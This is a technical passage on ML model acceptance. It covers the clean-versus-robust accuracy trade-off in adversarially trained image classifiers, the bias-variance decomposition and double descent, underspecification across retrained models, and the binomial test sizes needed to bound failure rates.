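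For a company that could obtain and run the best standard model, the top row comes closest to the clean accuracy it would give up by choosing the robust one. Isolating the effect of adversarial training would require two networks with the same architecture and training data, and none of the five rows compares such a pair. The robust model builds on a WideResNet-94-16 whose developers added 300 million synthetic images to the training set, and Raghunathan and colleagues found that extra images help standard models too.

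Bunzel tried two other adjustments, and neither changed the results much. Comparing each robust model with the best standard model of its own year gives nearly the same gaps, because the CIFAR-10 record has stood since 2020. Excluding standard models trained on extra data leaves the best score unchanged on all three collections. Bunzel warns that the labels used to identify these models are imprecise, so some may not have been excluded.

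The matched-architecture column needs more caution than the others. For 94 of its 184 models, Bunzel found no published accuracy for the exact architecture and used a related one instead. On CIFAR-10, Bunzel used the 95.34% accuracy of a WideResNet-40-8 for much larger networks, although the WideResNet-28-10 already has a published accuracy of 96.0%. This probably makes the CIFAR-10 gap look too small.

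On CIFAR-100, the substitution seems to have erred in the other direction, so the average gap of 17.5 points is probably too large. The most robust CIFAR-100 model has a clean accuracy of 75.13%, which Bunzel puts 20.21 points below its substitute. The substitute would then have an accuracy of 95.34%, exactly the CIFAR-10 figure for the WideResNet-40-8. A WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100, so Bunzel appears to have used a CIFAR-10 accuracy for a CIFAR-100 comparison. With exact matches only, the gap is 14.0 points on CIFAR-100, 7.9 and 4.0 on the two CIFAR-10 groups, and 8.5 on ImageNet, where every match was exact. These figures are safer, though the one for CIFAR-100 is based on only ten models.

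The ImageNet gap may also be understated, because Bunzel used older versions of some standard networks that have an improved training recipe. A few robust models are more accurate than their matched baselines, by at most 0.4 points.

*VanillaBench* is a single-author preprint, and some of its figure captions contradict its tables. According to one caption, no robust CIFAR-10 model exceeds 64% clean accuracy, but the mean in the tables is 87.5%. Another caption gives the median of the ten best standard ImageNet models as 93.58%, but the best model in the tables reaches only 91.0%. The numbers above come from the tables, which agree with RobustBench where the two overlap.

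### The current leaders on RobustBench

Bunzel's robust accuracies come from AutoAttack, the sequence of four attacks that RobustBench runs on its entries. Some of the attacks use the network's gradients, and others only observe its outputs. Croce and colleagues chose AutoAttack because it had lowered almost all the robust accuracies that researchers had reported for their own defences. They also exclude certain kinds of network, such as those with zero gradients, because standard attacks fail on them even when they are not robust.

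Developers can still tune a defence, deliberately or not, to withstand only these four attack programs. RobustBench therefore also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which researchers design against a specific model, and ranks each model by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found for it.

Bunzel's most robust CIFAR-10 model uses MeanSparse, a filter that developers add to a finished network to suppress small variations in its internal signals. The model's robust accuracy is 75.28% under AutoAttack but only 73.10% under an adaptive attack. The same network without the filter has 73.71%, so the adaptive attack changes the order at the top of the ranking.

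RobustBench shows the same pattern on CIFAR-100, where the filter raised the AutoAttack score from 42.67% to 44.78%, but an adaptive attack erased the gain, lowering the score to 42.25%. For a second CIFAR-10 network, the filter raised the score from 71.07% to 72.08%, and the adaptive attack lowered it to 68.94%.

As of April 2026, the CIFAR-10 leader under the 8/255 limit is the unfiltered WideResNet-94-16, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. The CIFAR-100 leader has 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy. The newest entries on both lists date from 2024, so the lists may be missing better results.

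### Extra data and larger networks

In 2018, adversarial training gave a CIFAR-10 network 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy. The current leaderboard leader's clean accuracy is 6.5 points higher, and its robust accuracy is almost 30 points higher. Most entries near the top use extra training images, many of them synthetic. Developers train an image generator on photographs, use it to produce millions of labeled images, and run adversarial training on the photographs and generated images together.

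RobustBench lists several networks of different sizes trained in this way, which makes it possible to see roughly what the images and the size each contribute:

| Network | Synthetic images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 (small) | 100 million, 2021 | 87.35% | 58.50% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 100 million, 2021 | 87.50% | 63.38% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million, 2021 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
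| WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million, 2023 | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million, 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The first three rows come from one paper and differ mainly in the size of the network. The largest network scored 7.6 points higher than the smallest on robust accuracy but only 1.4 points higher on clean accuracy.

The 2023 images came from a better generator. Trained with a fifth as many generated images as the 2021 version, the WideResNet-28-10 gained 4.9 points of clean accuracy and 3.9 points of robust accuracy. Image quality seems to matter more than quantity, although other training details may also have changed between the two papers.

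Clean accuracy rose much less in the last step, by only 0.4 points, even though the 2024 network is larger and was trained on six times as many synthetic images, about 6,000 for every original photograph. Robust accuracy rose by 3.0 points. Even larger networks and more synthetic images may continue to improve robustness without closing the remaining gap in clean accuracy.

Extra real images can improve clean and robust accuracy more than synthetic ones. A WideResNet-70-16 from 2021 reached 92.23% clean and 66.56% robust accuracy when trained with extra real images. The same paper's version trained with a million synthetic images instead reached 88.54% and 64.20%. Collecting more real images is harder for some applications than others, and harder for rare diseases than for cats and lorries.

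According to Bunzel, the average clean accuracy of new robust models on ImageNet rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024. This may be partly because researchers had long studied adversarial training mainly on small images and older networks. Singh, Croce and Hein developed a training scheme for modern architectures in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*.

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) used a much larger scale, with a network of a billion parameters and a billion training images. It limited the computation by doing most of the training in a light first stage, followed by a short, intensive second one. The network reached 71.0% robust accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack, compared with 62.12% for the most robust ImageNet model in Bunzel's comparison. *VanillaBench* therefore does not cover all of the most robust models.

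### Mixing a robust and a standard network

Developers can combine the outputs of a robust network and a standard one instead of training a single network to be both accurate and robust. However, an attacker can make the standard network confidently wrong. MixedNUTS, a method from 2024, relies on the tendency of robust networks to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong. It applies a nonlinear function to the robust network's outputs to exaggerate this difference, then averages the two networks' probabilities. Neither network needs further training.

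Suppose there are only two classes, dog and cat, and the average gives the robust network a weight of 0.6 and the standard network 0.4. An attacker alters a picture of a dog so that the standard network gives "cat" a probability of 100%. The robust network still gives "dog" 80%. A plain weighted average gives "dog" 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%, so the mixture misclassifies the picture. If the function first raises the robust network's 80% to 99.9%, "dog" gets about 60% and the mixture classifies the picture correctly.

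Suppose the robust network misclassifies an unaltered picture of a cat as "dog", with only 55% confidence. The same function might raise this to 73%, but "dog" would still get only 44% in the average. The standard network predicts "cat" with full confidence, which makes the combined answer correct.

On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS has 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy on RobustBench. The leading robust network, which has the same architecture as the robust half of the mixture, has 75.22% and 42.66%. The mixture is 7.9 points higher in clean accuracy and 0.9 points lower in robust accuracy, a far better trade-off than any other method here offers. On CIFAR-10, where robust networks lose less clean accuracy, MixedNUTS has 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy, compared with about 93.3% and 71% for robust networks of similar size trained with the same number of synthetic images.

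A related method, Adaptive Smoothing, uses a third network to decide how much weight each of the other two should have. It reaches a higher clean accuracy on CIFAR-100, 85.21%, but its robust accuracy is only 38.72%. (Bunzel credits MixedNUTS with the smallest gap in the CIFAR-10 group, 4.27 points, but the figure matches Adaptive Smoothing.)

Both methods run at least two networks on every input, which takes more memory and computing time than running one. Their robustness also depends on how the parts interact, so a test has to attack the whole mixture. The RobustBench figure for MixedNUTS comes from an adaptive attack of this kind.

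### Changes to adversarial training itself

Many papers try to reduce the loss of clean accuracy by changing the training procedure without changing the data or the network. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) started with training images near the decision boundary. These were images that the network classified correctly but that an attack limited to 0.8/255, a tenth of the usual limit, could make it misclassify. Weakening the attacks on these images during training hardly changed robust accuracy on the test images, and an appropriate reduction raised clean accuracy. Robustness dropped sharply when they weakened the attacks on the other images instead.

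The method therefore uses weaker attacks on images near the boundary. It also makes two randomly modified copies of each photograph, for example by cropping or flipping, attacks both, and blends the results into one picture. A second term in the loss penalizes the network when its output for this picture differs from its outputs for the two unattacked copies, blended in the same proportions. This is meant to let the network's internal response change gradually as an input changes, instead of forcing it to treat every altered version as identical.

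The gains are small. Across three image collections and two networks, clean accuracy changed by −0.1 to +2.0 points compared with plain adversarial training, and robust accuracy rose by 0.5 to 1.3 points. These are averages of three training runs, which typically varied by a few tenths of a point, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

A stronger version of the method reached 82.76% clean and 51.65% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a PreActResNet-18. The PreActResNet-18 in the table above, trained with 100 million synthetic images, has 4.6 points higher clean accuracy and 6.9 points higher robust accuracy. Wang, Ye and colleagues used no extra data, following the usual rules for such comparisons, but a developer who only wants a better model has no reason to follow those rules.

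Wang, Ding and Wang's sparse fine-tuning also changes only the training procedure. On Swin-B, another pretrained image network, it achieved robust accuracy 3.7 points higher than LoRA, with about the same clean accuracy. Like most results in this literature, this compares two robust models and does not measure how far the clean accuracy of either falls below that of a standard model.

### Which inputs bear the loss

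A loss of 8 points could mean that a model gets slightly worse on every class or much worse on a few. Xu and colleagues measured accuracy by class in *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2021). Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 93% clean and 67% robust accuracy on automobiles, but only 65% and 17% on cats. CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class, so a shortage of cat images does not explain the difference. They found no comparable disparity in standard models.

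A simplified version of the problem they analyse shows how this can happen. Suppose each input is a single number. Class A has a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 1, and class B has a mean of +3 and a standard deviation of 2. The classifier labels inputs below a threshold as A and inputs above it as B. The threshold with the lowest average error on unaltered inputs is −0.78, which misclassifies 1.3% of A and 3.0% of B.

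Suppose an attacker can now move any input by up to 2. The inputs of class A are packed closely together, so an attack brings many of them near the threshold. Moving the threshold towards B prevents more errors on A than it adds on B, and the average error under attack is lowest with the threshold at 0.24. On unaltered inputs, this threshold gets 0.06% of A and 8.4% of B wrong. The average clean error doubles from 2.1% to 4.2%, and the whole increase comes from B, which was already the harder class, while the error on A falls.

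Lee and colleagues found a similar imbalance between hard and easy training images. As the attack limit rose from 0 to 8/255, the networks' outputs moved considerably further from the correct labels for the 10,000 hardest images, but changed little for the 10,000 easiest. They did not break the results down by class, but a class with many hard images would presumably lose more accuracy.

Xu and colleagues propose correcting the imbalance during training, by giving more weight to classes that fall behind or by training those classes against larger attacks. An acceptance criterion can guard against the imbalance by setting a minimum accuracy for each class that matters.

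### Natural corruptions

The conflict is much weaker for natural corruptions such as noise, blur and fog. RobustBench has a separate list for CIFAR-10-C, which applies such corruptions to the CIFAR-10 test images. The August 2025 version includes 22 models besides a standard one. All 22 are more accurate than the standard model on corrupted images, and ten are also more accurate on clean ones. Three more are within 0.05 points of its clean accuracy.

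| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.78% | 73.46% |
| Leading entry, an ensemble of pruned networks | 96.56% | 92.78% |
| AugMix | 95.08% | 88.82% |
| Adversarial, total change 0.5 | 95.74% | 88.23% |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 92.23% | 82.82% |

AugMix blends several randomly altered versions of each training image with the original and trains the network to make similar predictions for all of them. Unlike adversarial training, it does not search for the worst alteration, so the network can still use features that only a deliberate attack would exploit.

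The last two rows come from the same paper and use the same type of network and extra real images. The network trained against the weaker attack is more accurate on both clean and corrupted images. The other two pairs of this kind in the list show the same order. Adversarial training can therefore help against natural corruptions, but beyond some point, raising the attack limit reduces accuracy on both kinds of image. A developer who is worried about fog and has no reason to expect an attacker would do better with a method designed for corruptions.

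The comparison is imperfect because the models differ in architecture and their developers designed most of them for this kind of test. One model was trained on images with Gaussian noise, one of the corruptions in the test, so its score is weaker evidence of how it handles corruptions it wasn't trained on.

Experiments on ImageNet support the view that clean accuracy is compatible with robustness, at least to common corruptions. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced a test with 75 corruptions and presented three methods and architectures that improved robustness to them without lowering clean accuracy.

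But higher clean accuracy does not by itself make a model less sensitive to corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich compared classifiers ranging from AlexNet, a 2012 network, to the much more accurate ResNets that followed, and found almost no change in relative robustness, which measures how much accuracy a model loses when the images are corrupted. For example, if corruption lowers one model's accuracy from 60% to 20% and another's from 75% to 35%, both lose 40 points, even though the second is more accurate on both clean and corrupted images.

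## Bias and variance of the trained model

An acceptance test evaluates one trained model, but retraining the same design produces a different model. How well the test result predicts the new model's performance depends on how much of their error the two models share.

### Splitting the squared error

For one input, let t be a measurement of the true value, y* the average of many such measurements, y the prediction of one trained model, and ȳ the average prediction of many models that developers train in the same way on different training sets. The error is then a sum of three parts:

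t − y = (t − y*) + (y* − ȳ) + (ȳ − y).

Squaring the sum gives three squares and three cross-products. The cross-products average to zero, because measurement errors average to zero, the deviations of single models from ȳ average to zero, and the two are independent of each other. This leaves

average squared error = noise + bias² + variance.

Noise is the average of (t − y*)², which no model can remove. Bias is the gap between y* and ȳ, and variance is the average squared distance of a single model's prediction from ȳ.

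The two designs of distance estimator from the first section, for an obstacle 50 metres away, give these figures when the measurements are free of noise:

| Design | Five trained models | Average | Bias² | Variance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 46, 47, 45, 46, 46 | 46 | 16 | 0.4 | 16.4 |
| Rival | 44, 56, 49, 53, 48 | 50 | 0 | 17.2 | 17.2 |

The total errors are almost equal, but the two designs would get different results in an acceptance test. If the criterion allows an error of 5 metres, all five models of the first design pass, but two of the five models of the second design fail. Engineers who notice the bias of the first design can add 4 metres to every output, which leaves an error of 0.4. No single correction works for all the models of the second design, because some give values that are too low and others give values that are too high.

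### Why classification errors do not split so neatly

A classifier's answer is either right or wrong, so each error counts as 1 and each correct answer as 0. Domingos, in *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition*, defines bias and variance for this case through the main prediction, the class that the largest number of trained models choose. Bias at an input is 0 if the main prediction is the best possible answer and 1 if it isn't. Variance is the share of models that depart from the main prediction. With two classes and no noise, the share of models that err is

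- the variance, if the main prediction is right;
- 1 minus the variance, if the main prediction is wrong.

Suppose ten trained detectors process two pictures, each containing a pedestrian. Six detectors find the pedestrian in the first picture and four in the second. The variance is 40% for both pictures, but the error is 40% for the first and 60% for the second. If the developers eliminated the variance, so that every detector gave the main prediction, the error would fall to zero on the first picture and rise to 100% on the second. Variance therefore lowers the average error when the main prediction is wrong.

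Domingos uses this to explain why unstable methods such as decision trees often do well. The benefit shrinks as the number of classes grows, because a model that departs from a wrong main prediction may choose another wrong class. The benefit is also only an average over the models that training could produce. A car carries just one of them, and if 40% of those models detect the second pedestrian, the car's detector has a 60% chance of being one that doesn't.

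Researchers disagree about these definitions. *Bias Plus Variance Decomposition for Zero-One Loss Functions* criticizes earlier definitions for allowing negative variance and proposes one that doesn't. In Domingos's scheme, variance is never negative, but it enters the expected loss with a minus sign on some inputs. A criterion that limits a classifier's variance therefore has to state which definition it uses.

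Most studies of neural networks avoid the problem by applying squared error to the probabilities a network assigns to the classes. If there are two classes and a network gives the correct one a probability of 0.7, its squared error is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. This error splits exactly as the distances did. These studies cannot separate the noise from the bias, so mislabelled images count towards the bias.

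### Larger models and double descent

According to the textbook account, a model with few parameters has high bias because it cannot represent the pattern in the data, while a model with many has high variance because it also fits the noise in its training set. As the number of parameters grows, the error on new data should fall and then rise, forming a U-shaped curve.

In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) found that the error often falls again after the U-shaped curve, a pattern called double descent. They trained a simple kind of network on 10,000 handwritten digits and varied the number of features it could combine. The error followed the U up to 10,000 features, where the model could only just fit every training example and was useless as a classifier. With still more features, the error fell again and ended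 below the lowest point of the U.

At the peak, the model has barely enough features to fit the data, so training must use whatever coefficients fit, even if they are extreme. With more features, many sets of coefficients fit, and the training method picks the set with the smallest overall size, as in the example of Raghunathan and colleagues. Belkin and colleagues illustrate this with curves through ten points. After scaling for the number of features, the coefficients had an overall size of about 695 with 40 features and 159 with 4,000, and the curve with 4,000 features was visibly smoother.

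For a network that sorts inputs into several classes, test error peaks when the number of parameters is roughly the number of examples times the number of classes. For ImageNet, that is about a billion parameters. Many ImageNet networks are smaller, and Belkin and colleagues expect the classical U-shaped curve to describe them better.

Total error alone does not show whether bias or variance causes such a curve. Neal (2019), in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, measured both and found no trade-off between them as networks became wider. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, measured them in networks from an eighth of the standard width to four times it. For each width, they split the CIFAR-10 training images at random into two halves, trained a model on each, and repeated this three times. Bias fell steadily as the networks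 became wider, while variance first rose and then fell.

Because bias was the larger part of total error, the total usually fell steadily as networks got wider. When Yang and colleagues replaced some training labels with random ones, variance grew enough to create a bump in total error, a pattern called double descent. Depth had a different effect from width. Deeper networks had lower bias but slightly higher variance.

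They also analysed a two-layer linear network with a random first layer, ample data and almost no regularisation. Suppose γ is the number of hidden units divided by the number of inputs. When γ is at most 1, bias² is proportional to (1 − γ)² and variance to γ(1 − γ), with the same constant. Their sum is therefore proportional to 1 − γ and falls linearly as γ increases, while the variance peaks at γ = ½. With so much data, the choice of training examples adds no variance, so all of it comes from the random first layer.

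Later theoretical work has refined this account. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), double descent does not contradict the decomposition and comes largely from variance, but larger models do not always do better. *Bayesian Double Descent* (2025) argues that Bayesian estimators, which combine the data with prior assumptions, can show the same curve. Bias does not always fall steadily as models grow. In *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026), which studies a simplified version of the models that generate images by removing noise, bias fell with size throughout in one setting but reached a minimum and rose again in another.

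These results weaken the common rule that developers should choose the smaller of two similarly accurate models because it will vary less. A network well past the peak can vary less than a network half its size. The rule is still sensible when there is too much data for the model to fit all of it, and small models have other advantages, such as speed and easier formal verification. But the number of parameters is a poor stand-in for variance, so developers who need low variance have to train several models and measure it.

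### Bias and variance under adversarial training

Adversarial training might raise bias and lower variance by constraining the network, or it might raise variance by forcing the decision boundary to wind around every altered training image. Yu, Yang and colleagues (2021) tested both ideas in *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition* by training CIFAR-10 networks with attack limits from 0 to 20/255 and measuring bias and variance on unaltered images.

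Bias rose steadily with the attack limit and made up most of the error. Variance rose and then fell, peaking near the limit at which the network could no longer classify nearly all its training images correctly under attack. The variance curve mirrors the one for network width, since a wider network fits its training data more easily and a larger attack limit makes the data harder to fit. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-100 and on ten classes of ImageNet, and when the limit applied to the total change to the image instead of the change to each pixel value.

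A popular explanation for the loss of clean accuracy does not account for the rise and fall of variance seen with images. It relies on a two-dimensional drawing in which a small box around each training point marks the permitted changes, and the boundary twists to avoid the boxes. Yu and colleagues found that variance only rose as the boxes grew in two dimensions, but that in 20 dimensions it rose and fell as it does for images. The two-dimensional drawing is therefore a poor guide to real networks. On the artificial data of Tsipras and colleagues, even a linear classifier reproduced the rise and fall of variance, although its bias dipped slightly before it rose.

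The trade-off between clean and robust accuracy comes mostly from bias. Training with a larger limit raises the bias on unaltered images and, as intended, lowers it on strongly attacked ones. Variance is the smaller part of the error in both cases. Retraining an adversarially trained network in the hope of a luckier result will therefore recover little of the lost clean accuracy, because nearly all the models it could produce share the loss.

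To recover more of it, they need methods that reduce bias. With a limit of 8/255, Yu and colleagues found that extra unlabelled images reduced both bias and variance, in line with the gains Raghunathan and colleagues obtained. Starting from a network already adversarially trained on other data mainly reduced bias. Beyond a certain width, making the network wider reduced bias only slightly.

On images with natural corruptions, training with small attack limits lowered both bias and variance compared with a standard model, and larger limits raised the bias again. This fits the RobustBench results for such images. Each model in these experiments was trained on only half of the usual images, so the limit at which variance peaks may differ with the full set.

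### Robust overfitting

Bias and variance also change during a single training run. In ordinary training, developers can usually continue long after the network has fitted its training data without reducing its accuracy on new images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that continuing adversarial training can increase robust error, which they call robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, robust error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first planned cut in the learning rate (the size of each parameter adjustment), then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, although the error on the training images kept falling.

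| Images and limit | Lowest robust error during training | Robust error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN), 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The simplest remedy is to stop training early and keep the best version of the network. Zhang and colleagues reported a robust error of 43.4% for TRADES, which looked like a clear improvement over plain adversarial training. But Rice and colleagues got 43.2% from plain adversarial training by stopping it early, and when they ran TRADES to the end, its error rose to 50.6%. The apparent advantage of TRADES came largely from when its developers stopped training.

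Rice and colleagues picked the best version by its error on the test images, so the figures in the middle column are somewhat too favourable. For an acceptance test, developers should choose the stopping point on a separate set of images and keep the test set for the final measurement.

Double descent does not explain why robust error gets worse during training. Robust error followed a double-descent curve as the networks grew, but changing their size did not stop the deterioration. Neither penalizing large parameters nor adding altered copies of the training images worked better than early stopping. Adding unlabelled images sometimes did, but robust error then varied widely from one pass through the data to the next.

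In Yu and colleagues' measurements on unaltered images, early stopping lowered variance and slightly raised bias. The total error fell for small attack limits, but the gain could only be limited because bias already accounted for most of the error.

### Equal test accuracy, different behaviour

Variance can barely show up in an ordinary accuracy test and still be large on other data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on test data resembling the training data. Nothing in the process then determines how those models differ on other data.

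One of their examples is an epidemic. Early on, the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Suppose the early data show growth of 0.2 a day. Values of β = 0.3 and D = 10 fit this perfectly, and so do β = 0.7 and D = 2. The first pair predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, while the second predicts fewer than 5%. Because both pairs fit the early data equally well, the forecast depends on the value of D from which the fitting program happened to start.

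D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in image classifiers. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard network, that differed only in their random seeds. They also trained 30 copies of BiT, a larger network, all starting from the same model pretrained on 300 million images. They tested all the copies on severely corrupted ImageNet pictures and on ObjectNet, a collection of photos of everyday objects in unusual settings. The table gives the mean accuracy, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

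| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, unaltered | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies of ResNet-50 had nearly the same scores on unaltered images, but their scores varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated images. If the scores are normally distributed, a threshold of 75.5% on unaltered images would pass almost every copy, while a threshold of 18% on pixelated images would fail about one in four. A copy's score on unaltered images did not reliably predict its score on corrupted ones.

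Models with equal scores can also disagree about individual images. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers for 16% of the unaltered ImageNet images on average, and for 51% of the ObjectNet images.

Most of the 56-point drop on pixelated images is common to all the copies. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that corruption raises bias more than variance. Reducing bias is therefore the better first step for a developer who wants higher average accuracy in poor conditions. But when the copies' average accuracy is near a threshold, the variance between them determines which ones pass.

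D'Amour and colleagues found related effects in systems closer to practical use. The performance of ten versions of a model for diabetic eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. The evidence was weaker for ten versions of a skin-condition model. Their accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall, but chance could account for the extra variation in most of those types.

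One hundred versions of a model all scored between 96.0% and 96.5% on a task that required working out which person a pronoun referred to. They differed far more in how strongly they associated occupations with a gender. The correlation between these associations and the share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

### What ensembling and regularisation trade

Developers can reduce variance by averaging the predictions of several models, which is called ensembling. For squared error, averaging k independently trained models divides the variance by k and leaves the bias unchanged. Averaging five models would reduce the rival distance estimator's average squared error from 17.2 to about 3.4, but the first design's only from 16.4 to 16.1. Models that share training data also share some of their errors, so the real gain is smaller.

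Voting among classifiers can lower accuracy. If three independent models each have a 60% chance of classifying a picture correctly, their majority is right 65% of the time, but if each has only a 40% chance, the majority is right 35% of the time. Ensembling therefore makes a design more consistent, including in its mistakes. It also multiplies the cost of running the system, though D'Amour and colleagues note that ensembles are useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

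Regularisation limits how closely a model fits its training data, for example by penalising large parameters or stopping training early. It typically increases bias but reduces variance. Suppose most obstacles in the training data are about 40 metres away, and the engineers pull every output of the rival estimator a fifth of the way towards 40. For an obstacle at 50 metres, the average prediction becomes 48, so bias² rises from 0 to 4. The variance falls from 17.2 to 11.0, so their sum falls from 17.2 to 15.0.

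For an obstacle at 10 metres, the same adjustment makes the average prediction 16 metres. If the variance was also 17.2 at this distance, the total error rises from 17.2 to 47, and the car overestimates the distance to a very close obstacle by an average of 6 metres. The average error over all distances can still fall, because such cases are rare. Developers who regularise a model should therefore separately check its bias in unusual and dangerous conditions.

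### Accepting a frozen model or a training process

Once engineers freeze a model's parameters, its variance across training runs becomes a fixed error. For example, an estimator that reads 44 metres at a point where the true value is 50 metres will read 6 metres short there every time.

To accept a frozen model, developers need to test that exact model, including under stress. Evidence from an earlier version of the same design, or from another point in the same training run, is not enough. They may train 50 models and keep the best if they confirm its performance on data they did not use to choose it.

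Sometimes the acceptance decision also covers models that have not been trained yet. A company may plan to retrain its detector every month, or a hospital may want to adapt a diagnostic model to its own cameras. The developers then submit a training process for acceptance, and the criterion has to apply to the range of models that process produces. The criterion might require that at least 95% of retrained models reach the threshold. The European aviation regulator's objectives for bias and variance likewise concern a family of models.

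One successful model is weak evidence that such a criterion is met. Suppose a developer trains a single ResNet-50, and it scores 22% on pixelated images, above the threshold of 20%. Given the mean and standard deviation that D'Amour and colleagues measured, about 55% of retrained copies would fail. The share could well be higher or lower in practice, because monthly retraining changes the data as well as the random numbers, and D'Amour and colleagues regard their method as a conservative check for underspecification.

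A developer can avoid relying on the training process by testing every new model before release, as if it were the first. If that is too slow or expensive, the developer has to train enough models in advance to estimate reliably how much they differ under the conditions that matter.

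## Bias and variance of the acceptance test

Developers who train several models to see how much they differ have to measure each one, and every measurement has an error of its own. Let p be the true failure rate of one fixed model under its operating conditions, and p̂ the rate that a test gives. Over many repetitions of the test with new cases,

average of (p̂ − p)² = (average of p̂ − p)² + variance of p̂.

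The mean squared error of the test is the square of its bias plus its variance. Adding more cases of the same kind reduces only the variance.

### A small real test and a large simulated one

Suppose a model's true failure rate, p, is 2%. The standard error of the rate measured on n independent cases is √(p(1 − p)/n). This is 0.63 percentage points for 500 real cases and 0.06 points for 50,000 simulated cases, so the simulated test looks ten times as precise.

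Now suppose the simulated scenes are a little too tidy, and the model fails on only 1.2% of them. The simulated test is then typically wrong by 0.80 percentage points, nearly all of it bias, and the 500 real cases give the better estimate. Even 307 real cases are enough to give a better estimate than a simulated test of any size.

The bias also leads to the wrong decision if the criterion limits the failure rate to 1.5%. The simulated test gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.1% to 1.3%, so the model passes comfortably even though its true failure rate is above the limit. The interval misses the true rate because the confidence level accounts only for random error, not bias.

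The acceptance criterion in Burton's *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) weights each input by how often it occurs under the operating conditions, and requires the system to behave acceptably with at least a given probability. For something like automated driving, nobody knows these weights exactly, so testers use the unweighted proportion of test cases that fail. This is a good substitute only if the test cases resemble those the system will meet. Burton adds that a lower permitted failure rate requires a more exact estimate.

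### The exact binomial bound

If a model with failure rate p goes through n independent trials, the probability of k failures or fewer is

the sum, for i from 0 to k, of [n!/(i!(n − i)!)] · pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ.

This probability falls as p rises. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability equals 5%. If the true failure rate were above this bound, a result this good would occur less than 5% of the time.

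When there are no failures, the sum shrinks to (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 1 − C, where C is the required confidence, gives

n = ln(1 − C)/ln(1 − p).

Quality Digest, a trade magazine, calls this the success run theorem and gives two examples. Demonstrating 90% reliability at 90% confidence takes 22 failure-free trials, and demonstrating 95% reliability at 95% confidence takes 59. For a failure-rate limit of 0.1% at 95% confidence, the formula and the software library `reliability` both give 2,995 trials.

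| Limit on the failure rate | Trials at 90% confidence | Trials at 95% confidence | Trials at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 23,025 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

If n trials produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence is about 3/n, so showing that the rate is ten times lower takes about ten times as many trials. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956 trials with no failures. Raising the confidence from 90% to 99% only doubles the number of trials.

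Testers can allow for failures by planning a larger test. For a limit of 1%, the exact bound permits one failure in 473 trials or two in 628. They have to choose the plan in advance. Suppose they run 299 trials, see one failure, and then add 174 more to try to meet the one-failure rule. A model with a true failure rate of 1% now has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5.0% to 7.6%.

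### False acceptance and false rejection

The confidence level caps the probability of false acceptance, which means passing a model whose failure rate isn't below the limit, but it doesn't cap the probability of false rejection, which means failing a model that is good enough. For example, the zero-failure test for a 1% limit requires 299 trials without a failure. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5% would fail this test 78% of the time.

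| True failure rate | Passes 299 trials with no failures allowed | Passes 1,950 trials with up to 12 failures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | almost always |
| 0.5% | 22% | 81% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% | almost never |

The larger test has the same risk of false acceptance at the limit but is far more likely to accept the model with a failure rate of 0.5%. It requires six and a half times as many trials. To have a 95% chance of passing the smaller test, a developer needs a model with a failure rate of about 0.017%, nearly 60 times lower than the limit.

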